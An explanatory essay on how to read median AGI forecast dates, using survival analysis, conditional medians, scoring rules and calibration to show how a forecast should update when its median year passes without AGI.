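# When the median date of an AGI forecast passes without AGI

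## What does a median AGI date say?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do almost any mental work as well as a skilled person. The public usually hears a forecast of its arrival as a single year. When that year passes without AGI, critics call the forecast wrong, and the forecaster answers that the year was a median, meaning they gave AGI only a 50% chance of arriving by then.

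A median AGI date normally comes from a probability distribution over arrival dates. The forecaster divides 100 percentage points among future years, and may put a few on "never". For example, a forecaster at year 0 might give AGI a 25% chance of arriving by year 3, 50% by year 6, 75% by year 14 and 90% by year 30. The remaining 10% covers everything later, including the possibility that AGI never comes. We will call this the example forecast.

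AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, calls this Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). Other forecasters use other definitions, and small differences in wording can shift the median by decades. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that when a 2023 survey asked AI researchers when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, the median answer was 2047. When the survey asked the same about every occupation, the median was 2116.

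### Survival and hazard

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for an event to happen, can describe such forecasts. *Probability Models in Survival Analysis*, an open textbook chapter, applies it to light bulbs, marriages and library loans. The chapter uses T for the time until the event, which it calls a "failure". In an AGI forecast, the "failure" is the arrival of AGI, and T is the time until then.

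The cumulative distribution function, F(t) = P(T ≤ t), is the chance that AGI has arrived by time t. The survival function, S(t) = 1 − F(t), is the chance that it has not. The median date is the time at which both equal 50%, which is year 6 in the example forecast. Other percentile dates are defined the same way. The 75th percentile date, for example, is the time at which F(t) = 75%, which is year 14 in the same forecast. Forecasters often give the 10th and 90th percentile dates together and call the period between them an 80% interval.

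| Year | Arrived by then, F | Not arrived, S | Points per year since the previous row | Yearly hazard since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 75% | 8.3 | 9% |
| 6 | 50% | 50% | 8.3 | 13% |
| 14 | 75% | 25% | 3.1 | 8% |
| 30 | 90% | 10% | 0.9 | 6% |

Half of the probability in the example forecast always lay after year 6. The forecaster put 25 points between years 6 and 14, 15 points between years 14 and 30, and 10 points beyond that, and did so at year 0, before anyone could accuse them of making excuses. If year 6 goes by without AGI, the forecast has a passed median, and the world is in the half of the distribution that the forecaster thought exactly as likely as the other half. (A median *year* is a little coarser than a median date. If the 50% mark falls in the spring of some year, then by New Year's Eve somewhat more than half of the probability has gone by.)

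The last column of the table uses the hazard rate. The density, f(t), is the pace at which F rises, in points per year. The hazard rate, h(t) = f(t) / S(t), divides the density by the probability still left. It is the chance per year that AGI arrives in the next short period, given that it has not arrived yet. The example forecast puts 25 points in the first three years and another 25 in the next three, so the average density is the same in both periods. But only 75 points remain at year 3, so the hazard rate rises from about 9% a year to about 13%, assuming it is constant within each period. It drops to 8% a year after year 6 and to 6% after year 14.

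A forecaster can have good reasons to expect a falling hazard, even for a technology that people keep working on. Present methods may get to AGI fairly soon, or they may lack something that takes decades to find, and a long wait without AGI suggests that something is missing. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, reasons similarly in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He thinks that if scaling up current systems has not produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, the missing piece may be a conceptual breakthrough.

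The median date determines none of this. A second forecaster who expects a constant hazard of about 11% per year would also have a median at year 6. Their 75th percentile date would be year 12 and their 90th would be year 20, a decade before the 90th percentile date in the example forecast.

### Why the peak comes before the median

The modal year is the single most likely year, where the probability curve peaks. In AGI forecasts, it usually isn't the year by which AGI will probably have arrived, though people easily confuse the two.

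The median comes after the peak because the curve is right-skewed. AGI cannot arrive before the day of the forecast but can arrive arbitrarily late, so the curve rises quickly and then trails off for decades. Only a small part of the area lies before the peak, so the date that divides the area in half falls some way into the tail. The mean, or average arrival date, is later still because it also depends on how far off the late dates are.

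A log-normal curve, one whose logarithm follows the familiar bell shape, makes this concrete. It has two parameters: μ, which sets the median at e^μ, and σ, which sets the spread. Its mode is e^(μ − σ²) and its mean is e^(μ + σ²/2). With a median of 6 years and σ = 1, which gives a curve fairly close to the example forecast but with a thinner tail, the numbers come out as follows:

| | Year | Chance that AGI has arrived by then |
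|---|---|---|
| Mode | 2.2 | 16% |
| Median | 6 | 50% |
| Mean | 9.9 | 69% |

On this curve, there is an 84% chance that AGI has not arrived by the mode, the single most likely moment. The two years centred on the median hold only about 13% of the probability. If the forecaster becomes less certain but keeps the same median, the mode moves earlier. Raising σ to 1.25 puts the mode at about year 1.3 and pushes the mean out to year 13. Someone who reported only the mode would appear to be getting more alarmed, even though they had only become less sure.

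Real forecasts have this shape. Ord reproduces one in his essay *Broad timelines* (2026): the distribution that Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, gave for AI that meets the TED-AI definition. It peaks in 2028, yet Kokotajlo put only a 27% chance on arrival by that point. His median year was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. (His group has since shortened its dates slightly, in its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026).)

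The order of mode, median and mean is only a rule of thumb, though textbooks often state it as a law. Von Hippel (2005) describes the exceptions. The rule holds for a large family of smooth curves with one peak, but it fails easily for distributions over whole numbers and for curves with several peaks. A tall, narrow spike of probability can put the mode almost anywhere while hardly moving the median and the mean. If a forecaster had a special reason to expect an AGI breakthrough in a particular later year, their forecast would have such a spike, and the modal year could fall after the median date.

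The mean has a worse problem. In the example forecast it depends heavily on the last 10 points, which the forecaster has placed only somewhere beyond year 30. If those points centre on year 50, the mean is around year 12. If they centre on year 200, it is around year 27. If any of them are assigned to "never", there is no finite mean, as the forum post *What do you mean by a two year AGI timeline* points out. In survival analysis terms, textbook survival functions fall to zero because every light bulb eventually fails, whereas an AGI survival function may level off above zero. The median is still finite as long as the chance that AGI ever arrives is above 50%. That is probably a large part of why forecasters settled on it, and the same post finds that when a forecasting site or survey states what its date means, it is very often the median.

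### How a curve becomes a year

A forecaster's belief is the whole curve, but people report a single year from it, mostly because a single year is easier for others to repeat. Adamczewski looked at how other authors had used the researcher survey with its two medians of 2047 and 2116. Of the 20 citing articles he checked, seven gave at least one of the two results. Six of those gave only the result for tasks, which is the earlier date, and none gave only the later one. The sample is tiny, but it fits his wider view that a single headline figure will spread furthest, whatever is published alongside it. He advises giving a range in the short version. Using his own analysis, which pools the two questions, he would write that the surveyed experts give a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, and leave out the 50% year, 2073.

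It is less clear whether readers would take in a range. In the discussion under Ord's essay, one commenter proposed giving three numbers, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentile dates, much as American universities report the test scores of the students they admit. Another replied that three numbers would only add to the confusion for more than nine people in ten. Ord thinks the best short summary of his view is "we don't know", though he concedes that this understates what a distribution contains. He still prefers it to "four years", Kokotajlo's median at the time, which he says almost everyone would hear as something like "between three and five".

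Titles and scenarios push towards one year for a different reason. A story about how AGI arrives has to be set at a particular time, and if everything in it goes roughly to plan, that time is early. A commenter on the same essay compared this to estimating a project. You might guess that the project will take six months but get only four when you write out the work step by step, because the other two months are a buffer for delays you can't name in advance. A concrete scenario leaves out the same buffer, so it tends to sit nearer the mode than the median. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, *AI 2027* kept its year after its lead author's median had moved to 2028, partly for this reason and partly because changing it would have been a nuisance.

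A single date is easier to plan around than a distribution, but using one can do real damage because the right date depends on what is being planned. Ord splits Kokotajlo's distribution by US presidential term, with 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. A government that planned only for the likeliest term would be preparing for about a third of the possibilities. It would have no hedge against an early arrival, and it would never begin the slow projects that would help if AGI comes late.

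A single date can also make people give up too soon. Ord had come to think he had no time to write another book, because a book takes about five years to have its effect. But his own distribution gives roughly a one-in-five chance of transformative AI (his term for AI that could take over the world and that doubles the pace of science) within five years. His survival function at year 5 is therefore about 80%, and the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. On the example forecast, where the survival function at year 5 is a little under 60%, the same book would lose more of its value but might still be worth writing.

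## What happens to a forecast when its median year passes without AGI?

Once a year has gone by without AGI, it can no longer be the arrival year. A forecaster who has learned nothing else should strike out the dates that have passed and scale up the rest until they add up to 100% again. Let s be the present and t some later date. The forecast originally had S(s) on everything after s, and F(t) − F(s) of that lay before t. The new chance that AGI arrives by t is therefore

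P(T ≤ t | T > s) = (F(t) − F(s)) / S(s)

where the vertical bar means "given that". The scaling treats all the remaining dates alike. In the example forecast, year 10 started out about three times as likely as year 20, and it is still about three times as likely after year 6 has passed.

The first three years without AGI remove 25 of that forecast's 100 percentage points of probability. Of the remaining 75, 25 lie between years 3 and 6, so the chance of AGI by year 6 falls from 50% to 33%. Three more years without AGI remove another 25 points. Half of the remaining 50 lie between years 6 and 14, so the new median is year 14, previously the 75th percentile date. The chance of AGI by year 30 falls from 90% to 80%.

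| Chance of AGI by | At year 0 | After 3 years without AGI | After 6 years without AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 6 | 50% | 33% | n/a |
| Year 14 | 75% | 67% | 50% |
| Year 30 | 90% | 87% | 80% |

The updated forecast's median is the conditional median, m, the date that splits the remaining probability in half. If F is the old cumulative curve and s is the date that has just passed, F(m) is halfway between F(s) and 100%, so F(m) = (1 + F(s)) / 2. When the old median passes, F(s) is 50% and m is the old 75th percentile date. If that date also passes without AGI, the median moves to the old 87.5th percentile date. A forecaster who publishes a 75th percentile date along with a median has therefore already given the next median, provided nothing else changes.

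One forecaster at the AI Futures Project gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. (An Automated Coder exists once a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.) If January 2030 passes without one, 20 of the remaining 40 points fall before January 2035, so that date becomes the new median. The forecaster had started from the group's computer model, which gave 70% and nearly 90%, and took about ten points off each because the model seemed too confident. Without that adjustment, the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2035, after a miss in 2030, would be nearly two in three instead of one in two.

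Medical statisticians use the same calculation and call the remaining wait the median residual lifetime. *reslife* (2023), a paper on software for the calculation, extends it to any percentile, such as the time by which 90% of those still alive will have died. *Estimation of mean residual life* (2017) credits Schmittlein and Morrison with starting the study of the median version in 1981, and describes a later application to a long-running study of breast cancer patients. Statisticians often prefer the median to the average remaining life because the average depends on all the longest survival times, which a study may end too early to observe. *A Causal Framework for Quantile Residual Lifetime* (2026) addresses how much longer a patient who has survived to a certain time on a treatment can expect to live.

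The formula uses only elapsed time, but forecasters also learn other things in the meantime. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, although three months without one should, taken alone, have pushed it slightly later. The formula also works only if the forecast accounts for whatever caused the delay. The AI Futures Project now forecasts what will happen if AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. If a government halted development in 2028 and January 2030 then passed without an Automated Coder, that condition would have failed, and nobody could calculate the new median from the old curve.

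### How far the median moves

Two people can agree that the median is year 6 but disagree completely about what to think if year 6 passes without AGI. The four forecasters below all start with that median.

| Shape of the forecast | New median after year 6 | Median wait from year 6 | Chance of AGI within the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 2 years | 7.3 | 1.3 years | 38% |
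| Uniform over years 0 to 12 | 9 | 3 years | 17% |
| Exponential (constant hazard) | 12 | 6 years | 11% |
| Log-normal, σ = 1.5 | 16.5 | 10.5 years | 8% |

A forecaster who uses a normal distribution expects AGI around year 6, give or take two years, so if it is late, it should arrive soon after. A forecaster who uses an exponential distribution expects the same 11% chance every year, so six years without AGI don't change their forecast for the next six. For a forecaster who uses a log-normal distribution, one standard deviation makes the wait 4.5 times longer or shorter than the median. If the median year passes without AGI, they take it as a sign that the wait may be long, possibly very long.

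Both forecasters gave AGI exactly a 50% chance of arriving by year 6, and both have moved their median dates only by following their original probability curves. An outsider who sees one date slip by 16 months and the other by a decade could still easily think that the second forecaster had made the bigger mistake or was being evasive.

The spread of a forecast also changes. In the example forecast, the middle half of the probability runs from year 3 to year 14 at the start, a span of 11 years. After year 6, it runs from about year 10 to about year 27, so the forecaster is less sure of the date despite knowing more. (These figures, and those for this forecast below, assume that the forecaster spread the points in each row of the earlier table evenly over its years.) A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data would shrink the uncertainty about its coding milestone.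 The project replied on its blog that on average it should, but that the uncertainty could easily grow if the milestone began to look further off, because it would then spread over more years of the right tail. In a uniform forecast, the middle half instead narrows from six years to three.

### "Always ten years away"

The conditional median doesn't wait for the old median to pass. It moves a little every day that AGI fails to arrive, and its speed has a simple formula. By definition, the survival function at the conditional median is half of what it is now: S(m) = S(s) / 2. When the present moves forward by a small step, S(s) falls by f(s) times the step, so the right-hand side falls by half of that. The left-hand side has to fall by the same amount, and it falls by f(m) for every year that m moves. The speed is therefore

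dm/ds = f(s) / (2 f(m))

or the probability density now, divided by twice the density at the conditional median.

With a constant hazard, the density is always the same fraction of the remaining probability. Half as much probability remains at m as now, so f(m) is half of f(s), the median moves exactly one year per year, and the wait stays the same length. With a uniform forecast, the density is the same everywhere, so the median moves half a year per year and the wait shrinks by six months each year. In the example forecast, the median moves about 1.3 years per year during the first six years and 1.7 from year 6 to year 14, so each of those years without AGI makes the wait longer.

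A forecaster can coherently say that AGI is ten years away, year after year, if their forecast has the right shape. Somebody who gives AGI a 6.7% chance each year that it hasn't yet arrived will always have a median ten years off. They are also committed to a 75% chance within 20 years and about a 97% chance within 50. Somebody whose forecast was uniform over 20 years also starts with a median of ten years, but after ten years without AGI, their median should be five years away. If they still say ten, something other than the passage of time has changed their mind, and it is fair to ask what. A listener can tell the two apart by asking for a second number, such as the 90th percentile date, which at the start is 33 years away for the first forecaster and 18 for the second.

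Under some forecasting methods, the estimated wait for AGI can grow as years pass without it. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, published a framework by the researcher Tom Davidson that treats the inputs to AI research as trials, each of which might have produced AGI but failed to. It starts from Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance that the next trial succeeds from the record so far alone. After n failures and no successes, that chance is 1 / (n + 2). Epoch AI, a research group, explains the framework with calendar years as the trials. It counts 65 failures between 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference that launched the field, and 2021.

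Laplace's rule on its own would then give a 1 in 67 chance for the following year and a median wait of 66 years. Every further failure adds a year to the wait, so the median date moves two years per year. Starting from a lower chance on the first trial, as the framework allows, lengthens the wait, but the median date still moves two years per year. Someone who reasons this way isn't making excuses when their date moves back, because they think the chance per trial is unknown and each failure is weak evidence that it is low.

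### The hope function

As years pass without AGI, a forecaster can become more confident that it will arrive in the next year and less confident that it will arrive by a fixed date. In the example forecast, the chance of AGI in the coming year rises from 8% at year 0 to 11% at year 3 and 14% at year 5, while the chance of AGI by the end of year 6 falls from 50% to 33% and then to 14%.

The chance of AGI by a fixed date t always falls as time passes without AGI. At the current date s, that chance is 1 − S(t) / S(s), where S is the original forecast's probability that AGI has not arrived by a given date. S(t) is fixed, while S(s) shrinks as s advances. The chance of AGI within the next year can rise or fall because it depends on the hazard, the rate of arrival given that AGI has not yet arrived.

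Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, tested whether people can see this. In one of their problems, there is an 80% chance that an assistant put a lost letter in a desk with eight drawers, and if so, it is equally likely to be in any of them. You open the drawers one at a time and have not found it yet. The task is to give the chance that the letter is in the desk and the chance that it is in the next drawer.

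We can get the answer by adding two imaginary drawers that stand for "somewhere else", which makes ten equally likely places. After one empty drawer, nine places remain, seven of them in the desk. After seven, three places remain, one of them in the desk.

| Empty drawers so far | Letter is in the desk | Letter is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
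| 7 | 33% | 33% |

The experiment had 61 participants, all undergraduates or final-year high school students in Massachusetts. Each answered one question about long-term hope (that the letter is in the desk at all) and one about short-term hope (that it is in the next drawer). One of the two questions used a late-night bus that might have stopped running instead of the letter. Thirty-five participants gave answers in which long-term hope fell and 27 gave answers in which short-term hope rose, but only 12 got both directions right. Nobody gave the right numbers.

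About two thirds of the answers kept one of the starting probabilities fixed. Some participants insisted that the chance of the letter being in the desk was 80%, "and that's it!" Others kept the chance for every drawer at 10%. Several defended this by analogy with coin tosses or lotteries, having learned that past outcomes don't affect later ones. That is true of coin tosses, but finding a drawer empty gives information about where the letter is.

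The researchers then described a desk with ten drawers, two of them locked, so that the two extra drawers were real. A third of 54 new participants got the numbers right. In another group of 109, who answered both the long-term and the short-term question, 56% of the answers were right. But none of these 163 people solved the equivalent bus problem that followed. Falk and colleagues suggest that nothing in the bus story corresponds to the locked drawers.

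Headlines about an AGI forecast usually give only its median year and leave out the half of the probability that falls later. Someone who hears only that the median is year 6 can't work out how the forecast should change if year 3 passes without AGI.

The desk's drawers are all equally likely, but in the example forecast each later year holds less probability, so the chance for the next year drops from 14% to 6% once year 6 has passed. Falk and colleagues also considered an absent-minded professor who forgets which drawers she has opened and may search the same one twice. In that case both hopes fall with every failure, though more slowly. Much of the disagreement about AGI is over which searcher AI research resembles. If each year of work rules something out, such as a larger amount of computing power, the chance of AGI in the coming year can rise. If researchers are mostly retrying the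 same ideas, it should fall.

### What should drift and what shouldn't

The falling numbers above are consistent with the rule that a person's probabilities should not drift predictably. Under that rule, if you expect to be less confident next month, you should be less confident now. The numbers fall while AGI has not arrived, but the average over all outcomes stays the same. The example forecaster gives a 50% chance at year 0 that AGI arrives by year 6. In 25 cases out of 100, AGI arrives within the first three years and the probability rises to 100%. In the other 75, it falls to 33% by year 3. The average is still 50% because the likely small fall balances the unlikely large rise.

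Medians have no such balance. In the 75 cases without AGI, the median moves from year 6 to year 10. Even if the forecaster averages in the actual arrival dates from the other 25 cases, which average about year 1.5, the result is nearly year 8. The forecaster can therefore predict at year 0 that the date will probably move later, and by how much, without having any reason to change it now. A median depends only on where the probability divides in half, so the length of the tail doesn't affect it at first. The length starts to affect it as time passes and the median moves into the tail.

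The people who compare forecasts also see only some of the cases. If AGI came in year 2, nobody is arguing in year 3 about whether the forecasters were too early. Everyone still having that argument is in one of the 75 cases in which elapsed time lowered the probability of every fixed date and pushed the median later. To them, even perfectly calibrated forecasters would seem to keep moving their dates later. Elapsed time explains only as much of the delay as the original curve implies. If the example forecaster's median has moved to year 15 by year 3, elapsed time accounts for four of the nine years it moved, and the other five need some other reason.

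### Does the yearly chance fall after 2030?

How much later a median near 2030 would move if that year passed without AGI depends on the hazard afterwards, meaning the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it hasn't already. Many AI forecasters expect the hazard to fall. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, updated in October 2026, gives the fullest current version of the argument. AI improves through more computing power and better algorithms, so AGI is most likely to arrive while the resources going into both are growing fastest. They are growing fastest now, and they can't keep growing at this rate.

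The computing power available for AI is growing about threefold a year, partly because AI chips have been taking over factory capacity that used to make chips for phones. AI chips already use about half of the most advanced capacity, so after one more doubling, growth would depend on building new factories. These need lithography machines that only one company, ASML, makes, and ASML might be able to support only about 20% more chips a year from 2029. If each chip also got 30% better every year, computing power would grow by about 1.5 times a year, down from 3 to 5 times recently. Finding new algorithms also takes an exponentially growing research workforce, and at some point there won't be enough people to sustain that growth. If growth in both computing power and the research workforce slows sharply, progress that used to take two years might take five to seven.

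Dwarkesh Patel summarized the argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast website in 2025 as "It's either this decade or bust," but immediately softened "bust" to a lower probability of AGI per year. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* supports the first half of the argument, finding that growth in computing power could continue until 2030, when the largest models would use about 1,000 times as much as the largest in 2025.

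How much the hazard falls depends on what counts as a trial. Davidson's framework allows a trial to be a calendar year or a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power used to develop an AI system. If that amount grows fourfold a year, there are about 139 of these 1% trials a year, and if it grows by a factor of 1.5, there are about 41. Someone who thinks AGI requires some unknown level of computing power should therefore cut the yearly chance by about 70% when growth slows from the first rate to the second, while someone who thinks AGI depends on how many years researchers spend on the problem has no reason to cut it.

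Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how slower growth in computing power would affect AI's time horizon. This is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI completes half the time. Time horizon and computing power had both grown exponentially since 2019. They assumed that experiments, which need computing power, limit the discovery of better algorithms. Under that assumption, halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Using OpenAI's projections of its spending, they found that AI would manage month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. For success on 80% of month-long tasks, the delay was seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens during the slowdown.

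Those dates already look too late. The paper started from a time horizon that doubled every seven months, and 80,000 Hours now puts the doubling time at about four months. It also attributes much of the recent progress to a new way of training models to reason, so growth in computing power is probably not the only cause. Still, the direction of the effect seems right to members of both camps. Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job like a human by 2032, and the AI Futures Project expected its milestones sooner, but both expected growth in computing power to slow.

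They disagree more about whether AI will have taken over the research by then. Whitfill and colleagues assume it will not have, and say that their model holds only until such a feedback loop starts. If AI systems can replace scarce researchers, the yearly chance of AGI could keep rising through the 2030s even as chip production slows. More spending could also loosen the limits. 80,000 Hours points out that TSMC, which makes the world's leading AI chips, has spent only $150 billion on new capacity in five years, a small sum if AI comes to earn trillions. It therefore claims only that the yearly chance falls substantially if AI that can contribute to AI research has not arrived before 2028–2032.

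Ord's *Broad timelines* divides Kokotajlo's distribution by presidential term, with 28% for the current term, 35% for the next and 13% for the one after. These figures imply yearly chances of roughly 11%, 15% and 10%, given no AGI before each term begins, so the hazard rises and then falls. The yearly chance is highest between 2029 and 2033, although the single most likely year is 2028. The hazard normally peaks after the density does, because the remaining probability keeps shrinking. If the current term ends without AGI, Kokotajlo's median moves from 2030 to about the start of 2033. If the next term does too, the median moves past January 2037.

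80,000 Hours gives rougher odds: 40% for transformative AI within the next few years, 30% for a slower path that gets there before 2036, and 30% for everything else. If the fast path fails, the chance by 2036 falls from 70% to 50%, because the slower path accounts for half of the remaining probability. The organisation warns that its odds can move by 25 points depending on the day. With 50% on the fast path and 20% on the slower one, the chance by 2036 would still start at 70%, but it would fall to 40% if the fast path failed.

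## How strongly does a passed median count against the forecaster?

A passed median is evidence against the forecaster, but it doesn't refute the forecast. It would do that only if the forecaster had ruled out AGI arriving after the median date, and a median leaves a 50% chance that AGI hasn't arrived by then. The outcome counts against the forecaster to the extent that somebody else thought it more likely.

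### Fifty per cent against five

The Bayes factor measures how strongly an observation favours one forecast over another. It is the observation's probability under the first forecast divided by its probability under the second. Suppose a forecaster gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by year 6 and a rival gave it 5%. The rival then gave a 95% chance to year 6 passing without AGI, and the forecaster gave it 50%. If that happens, the Bayes factor is 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9 in the rival's favour. A reader who had trusted the two equally should now put about 66% on the rival. A reader who had put 80% on the forecaster should lower that to about 68%, and so still favour the forecaster.

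If AGI had arrived by year 6, the Bayes factor would have been 0.5 / 0.05 = 10 in the forecaster's favour. The rival had a high chance of gaining a little support and a low chance of losing a lot.

A passed median can at most double the odds against the forecaster. The forecaster gave a 0.5 probability to AGI not arriving by that date, so even a rival who was certain it would not arrive gets a Bayes factor of only 1 / 0.5 = 2. For any other date t, the maximum is 1 / S(t), where S(t) is the probability the forecaster gave to AGI not arriving by t. This is 4 at the 75th percentile date and 10 at the 90th.

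The log score turns the same comparison into a penalty. It is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. When year 6 passes without AGI, the forecaster scores 1 bit and the rival 0.07 bits. The gap of 0.93 bits is the base-2 logarithm of 1.9, the ratio of their probabilities. If AGI had come in time, the rival would have scored 4.3 bits and the forecaster still 1 bit, because a 50% forecast scores 1 bit either way. The forecaster's score on whether AGI would arrive by the median date was therefore fixed when they published the forecast.

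This scoring rule also encourages honesty. A forecaster who believes 50% but says 20%, to sound more sober, should expect a worse score, 1.32 bits instead of 1. Rules under which people do best by reporting exactly what they believe are called strictly proper, and *A Proper Scoring Rule for Validation of Competing Risks Models* (2021) traces this one to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952.

### Scoring an event that hasn't happened

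The year-6 question has a yes-or-no answer, but the forecaster published a whole probability distribution, and nobody yet knows when AGI will arrive. Statisticians have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends. They call these observations censored, meaning they know only that the event had not happened by a certain time. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) gives the log score for such data. If the event happens at time t, the score is −log f(t), where f is the forecast's probability density. If it has not happened by the last observation time c, the score is −log S(c), where S(c) is the forecast probability that it happens after c. *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (2023) includes a proof that the log score remains strictly proper when extended to censored data.

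Under this rule, the example forecast's total penalty is 0.4 bits after three years without AGI, 1 bit after six, 2 bits after 14 and 3.3 bits after 30. Moving the median later does not reduce this penalty.

The penalty is provisional, though. If the rival assigns AGI a constant yearly chance that adds up to 5% by year 6, their median is 81 years away, and the forecasts compare as follows.

| Years without AGI | Bayes factor for the rival so far | Bayes factor for the example forecaster if AGI arrives within the next year |
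|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 4.4 | 1.3 |

The last column covers the whole record, including the years of waiting. At year 6 the rival is ahead, and the rival's lead grows with each year that passes without AGI. But if AGI arrived before year 30, the example forecaster would be ahead, because they had put more probability on the year it arrived than the rival did.

*A Proper Scoring Rule for Validation of Competing Risks Models* shows that the log score remains strictly proper if the censoring is non-informative, meaning roughly that the time when observation stops gives no clue about when the event would have happened. People who argue about AGI forecasts can easily go wrong in a similar way if they score the forecasts only when a famous date has passed without AGI, because their tally will include only misses.

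### The ideas behind a forecast can suffer more than the forecast

Forecasters often reach 50% by averaging over different accounts of how AI progress works. Suppose a forecaster has a fast model, in which present methods are nearly enough and AGI has an 80% chance of arriving by year 6, and a slow model, in which something is missing and the chance is 10%. They put a weight of 4/7 (57%) on the fast model and 3/7 on the slow one. Overall that gives

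(4/7 × 80%) + (3/7 × 10%) = 50%

The probability of reaching the end of year 6 without AGI was 20% under the fast model and 90% under the slow one, so that outcome gives a Bayes factor of 4.5 in favour of the slow model. The weight on the fast model falls from 4/7, or 57%, to (4/7 × 0.2) / 0.5, or 23%. The forecaster has lost 1 bit, as anyone with that median would, but they should now think that the fast model, which they had favoured, is probably wrong.

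A forecaster who averages a fast and a slow model doesn't have to lower the forecast again for losing confidence in the fast one, because updating the overall curve on the absence of AGI already accounts for that. Suppose the fast model gives a 95% chance of AGI by year 14 and the slow model 25%, for a weighted average of 65%. If AGI hasn't arrived by year 6, the overall median, those chances become 75% and 17%, and their average under the updated weights is 30%. Removing the first six years from the overall curve and rescaling gives the same 30%, (65 − 50) / 50.

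A forecaster can make the mistake of moving their median date without lowering their confidence in the fast model. If they still put 57% on that model after year 6, they will give AGI a 50% chance by year 14, where their own earlier numbers imply 30%. They may well believe they have updated, since their median has moved eight years.

Another forecaster might have reached 50% from a single model in which breakthroughs arrive at random at a steady rate. Six years without AGI wouldn't move them towards a rival model, because they have none. The same passed median can therefore lead one forecaster to give up their main idea while barely changing another's view. Outsiders can't tell which has happened unless the forecasters have explained how they reached 50%.

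### Why one miss cannot test calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they give a 50% chance happen about half the time. A single event either happens or doesn't, so one AGI date can't show whether a forecaster is calibrated, and judging that takes many forecasts.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, collected expert forecasts for nearly 20 years in the project behind his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes of a political or economic question, such as whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. Tetlock had enough of these judgements to compare the chances the experts gave with how often the outcomes happened. He told Knowledge at Wharton, in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, that when the experts were 90% confident of something,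 it happened about 70% of the time.

A run of misses begins to count against a forecaster if the events are independent. If a forecaster gives five independent events a 50% chance each, the chance by those forecasts that none of them happens is 1 in 32, or about 3%. But if five forecasters each give AGI a 50% chance by the same year, they are all forecasting one event, so the chance by their forecasts that they all miss is 50%.

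Forecasts of different events can be nearly as dependent on each other. Suppose the forecaster with the fast and slow models predicts five AI milestones, each with an 80% chance of arriving on time if the fast model is right and a 10% chance if the slow one is. Each milestone has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that all five are late is about 25%, nearly all of it from the case where the slow model is right. A critic who treated the five misses as independent would calculate a chance of about 3% and overstate the case against the forecaster about eightfold. The critic would still be right to reject the fast model, whose weight would have fallen from 57% to less than 0.1%. AGI forecasters read each other's work and rely on the same trends in computing power and benchmarks, so several of them missing together is much closer to one miss than to several.

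### Can any date refute the forecast?

A sceptic may object that this excuses forecasters too easily. If the median date passes, the forecaster can reply that they left half the probability for later. If the 75th percentile date passes, they can point to the remaining quarter. If they gave a few percent to AGI never arriving, they can keep doing this forever, so no date can refute the forecast and it seems to have no content.

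The sceptic is right that no date strictly refutes the forecast, but the same is true of any probability other than 0% or 100%, including those in weather forecasts. Scientists still reject probabilistic theories, usually by appeal to Cournot's principle. *Cournot's principle for measure-theoretic probability* (Bruno, 2024) states it for a single trial as the claim that an event with probability close to 1 is nearly certain to occur. If something happens that a forecaster called very improbable, the principle discredits the forecast.

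The critic has to choose the improbable event in advance. The example forecaster gives AGI about a 0.06% chance of arriving in any particular week of year 10, so if it arrived that year, someone could always say afterwards that the forecaster had thought an arrival that week nearly impossible. "No AGI by the 90th percentile date" is a fair test because everyone can name it at the start. Statisticians most often use a 5% threshold, which here means the 95th percentile date. Both thresholds are conventions, and the 5% one will wrongly discredit one in 20 good forecasts.

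The dates vary enormously with the shape of the curve, even among the four forecasts compared earlier, which share a median at year 6.

| Shape of the forecast | 90th percentile date | 95th percentile date | Probability density at year 7, in points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 2 years | Year 8.6 | Year 9.3 | 17.6 |
| Uniform over years 0 to 12 | Year 10.8 | Year 11.4 | 8.3 |
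| Exponential (constant hazard) | Year 20 | Year 26 | 5.1 |
| Log-normal, σ = 1.5 | Year 41 | Year 71 | 3.8 |

Cournot's principle can discredit the normal forecast within about three years of the median, but it can't discredit the log-normal one for decades. Real AGI forecasts are closer to the log-normal one. Kokotajlo's 80% interval ran past 2050, so a critic who insisted on waiting until the 90th percentile date to reject his forecast would have to wait a quarter of a century.

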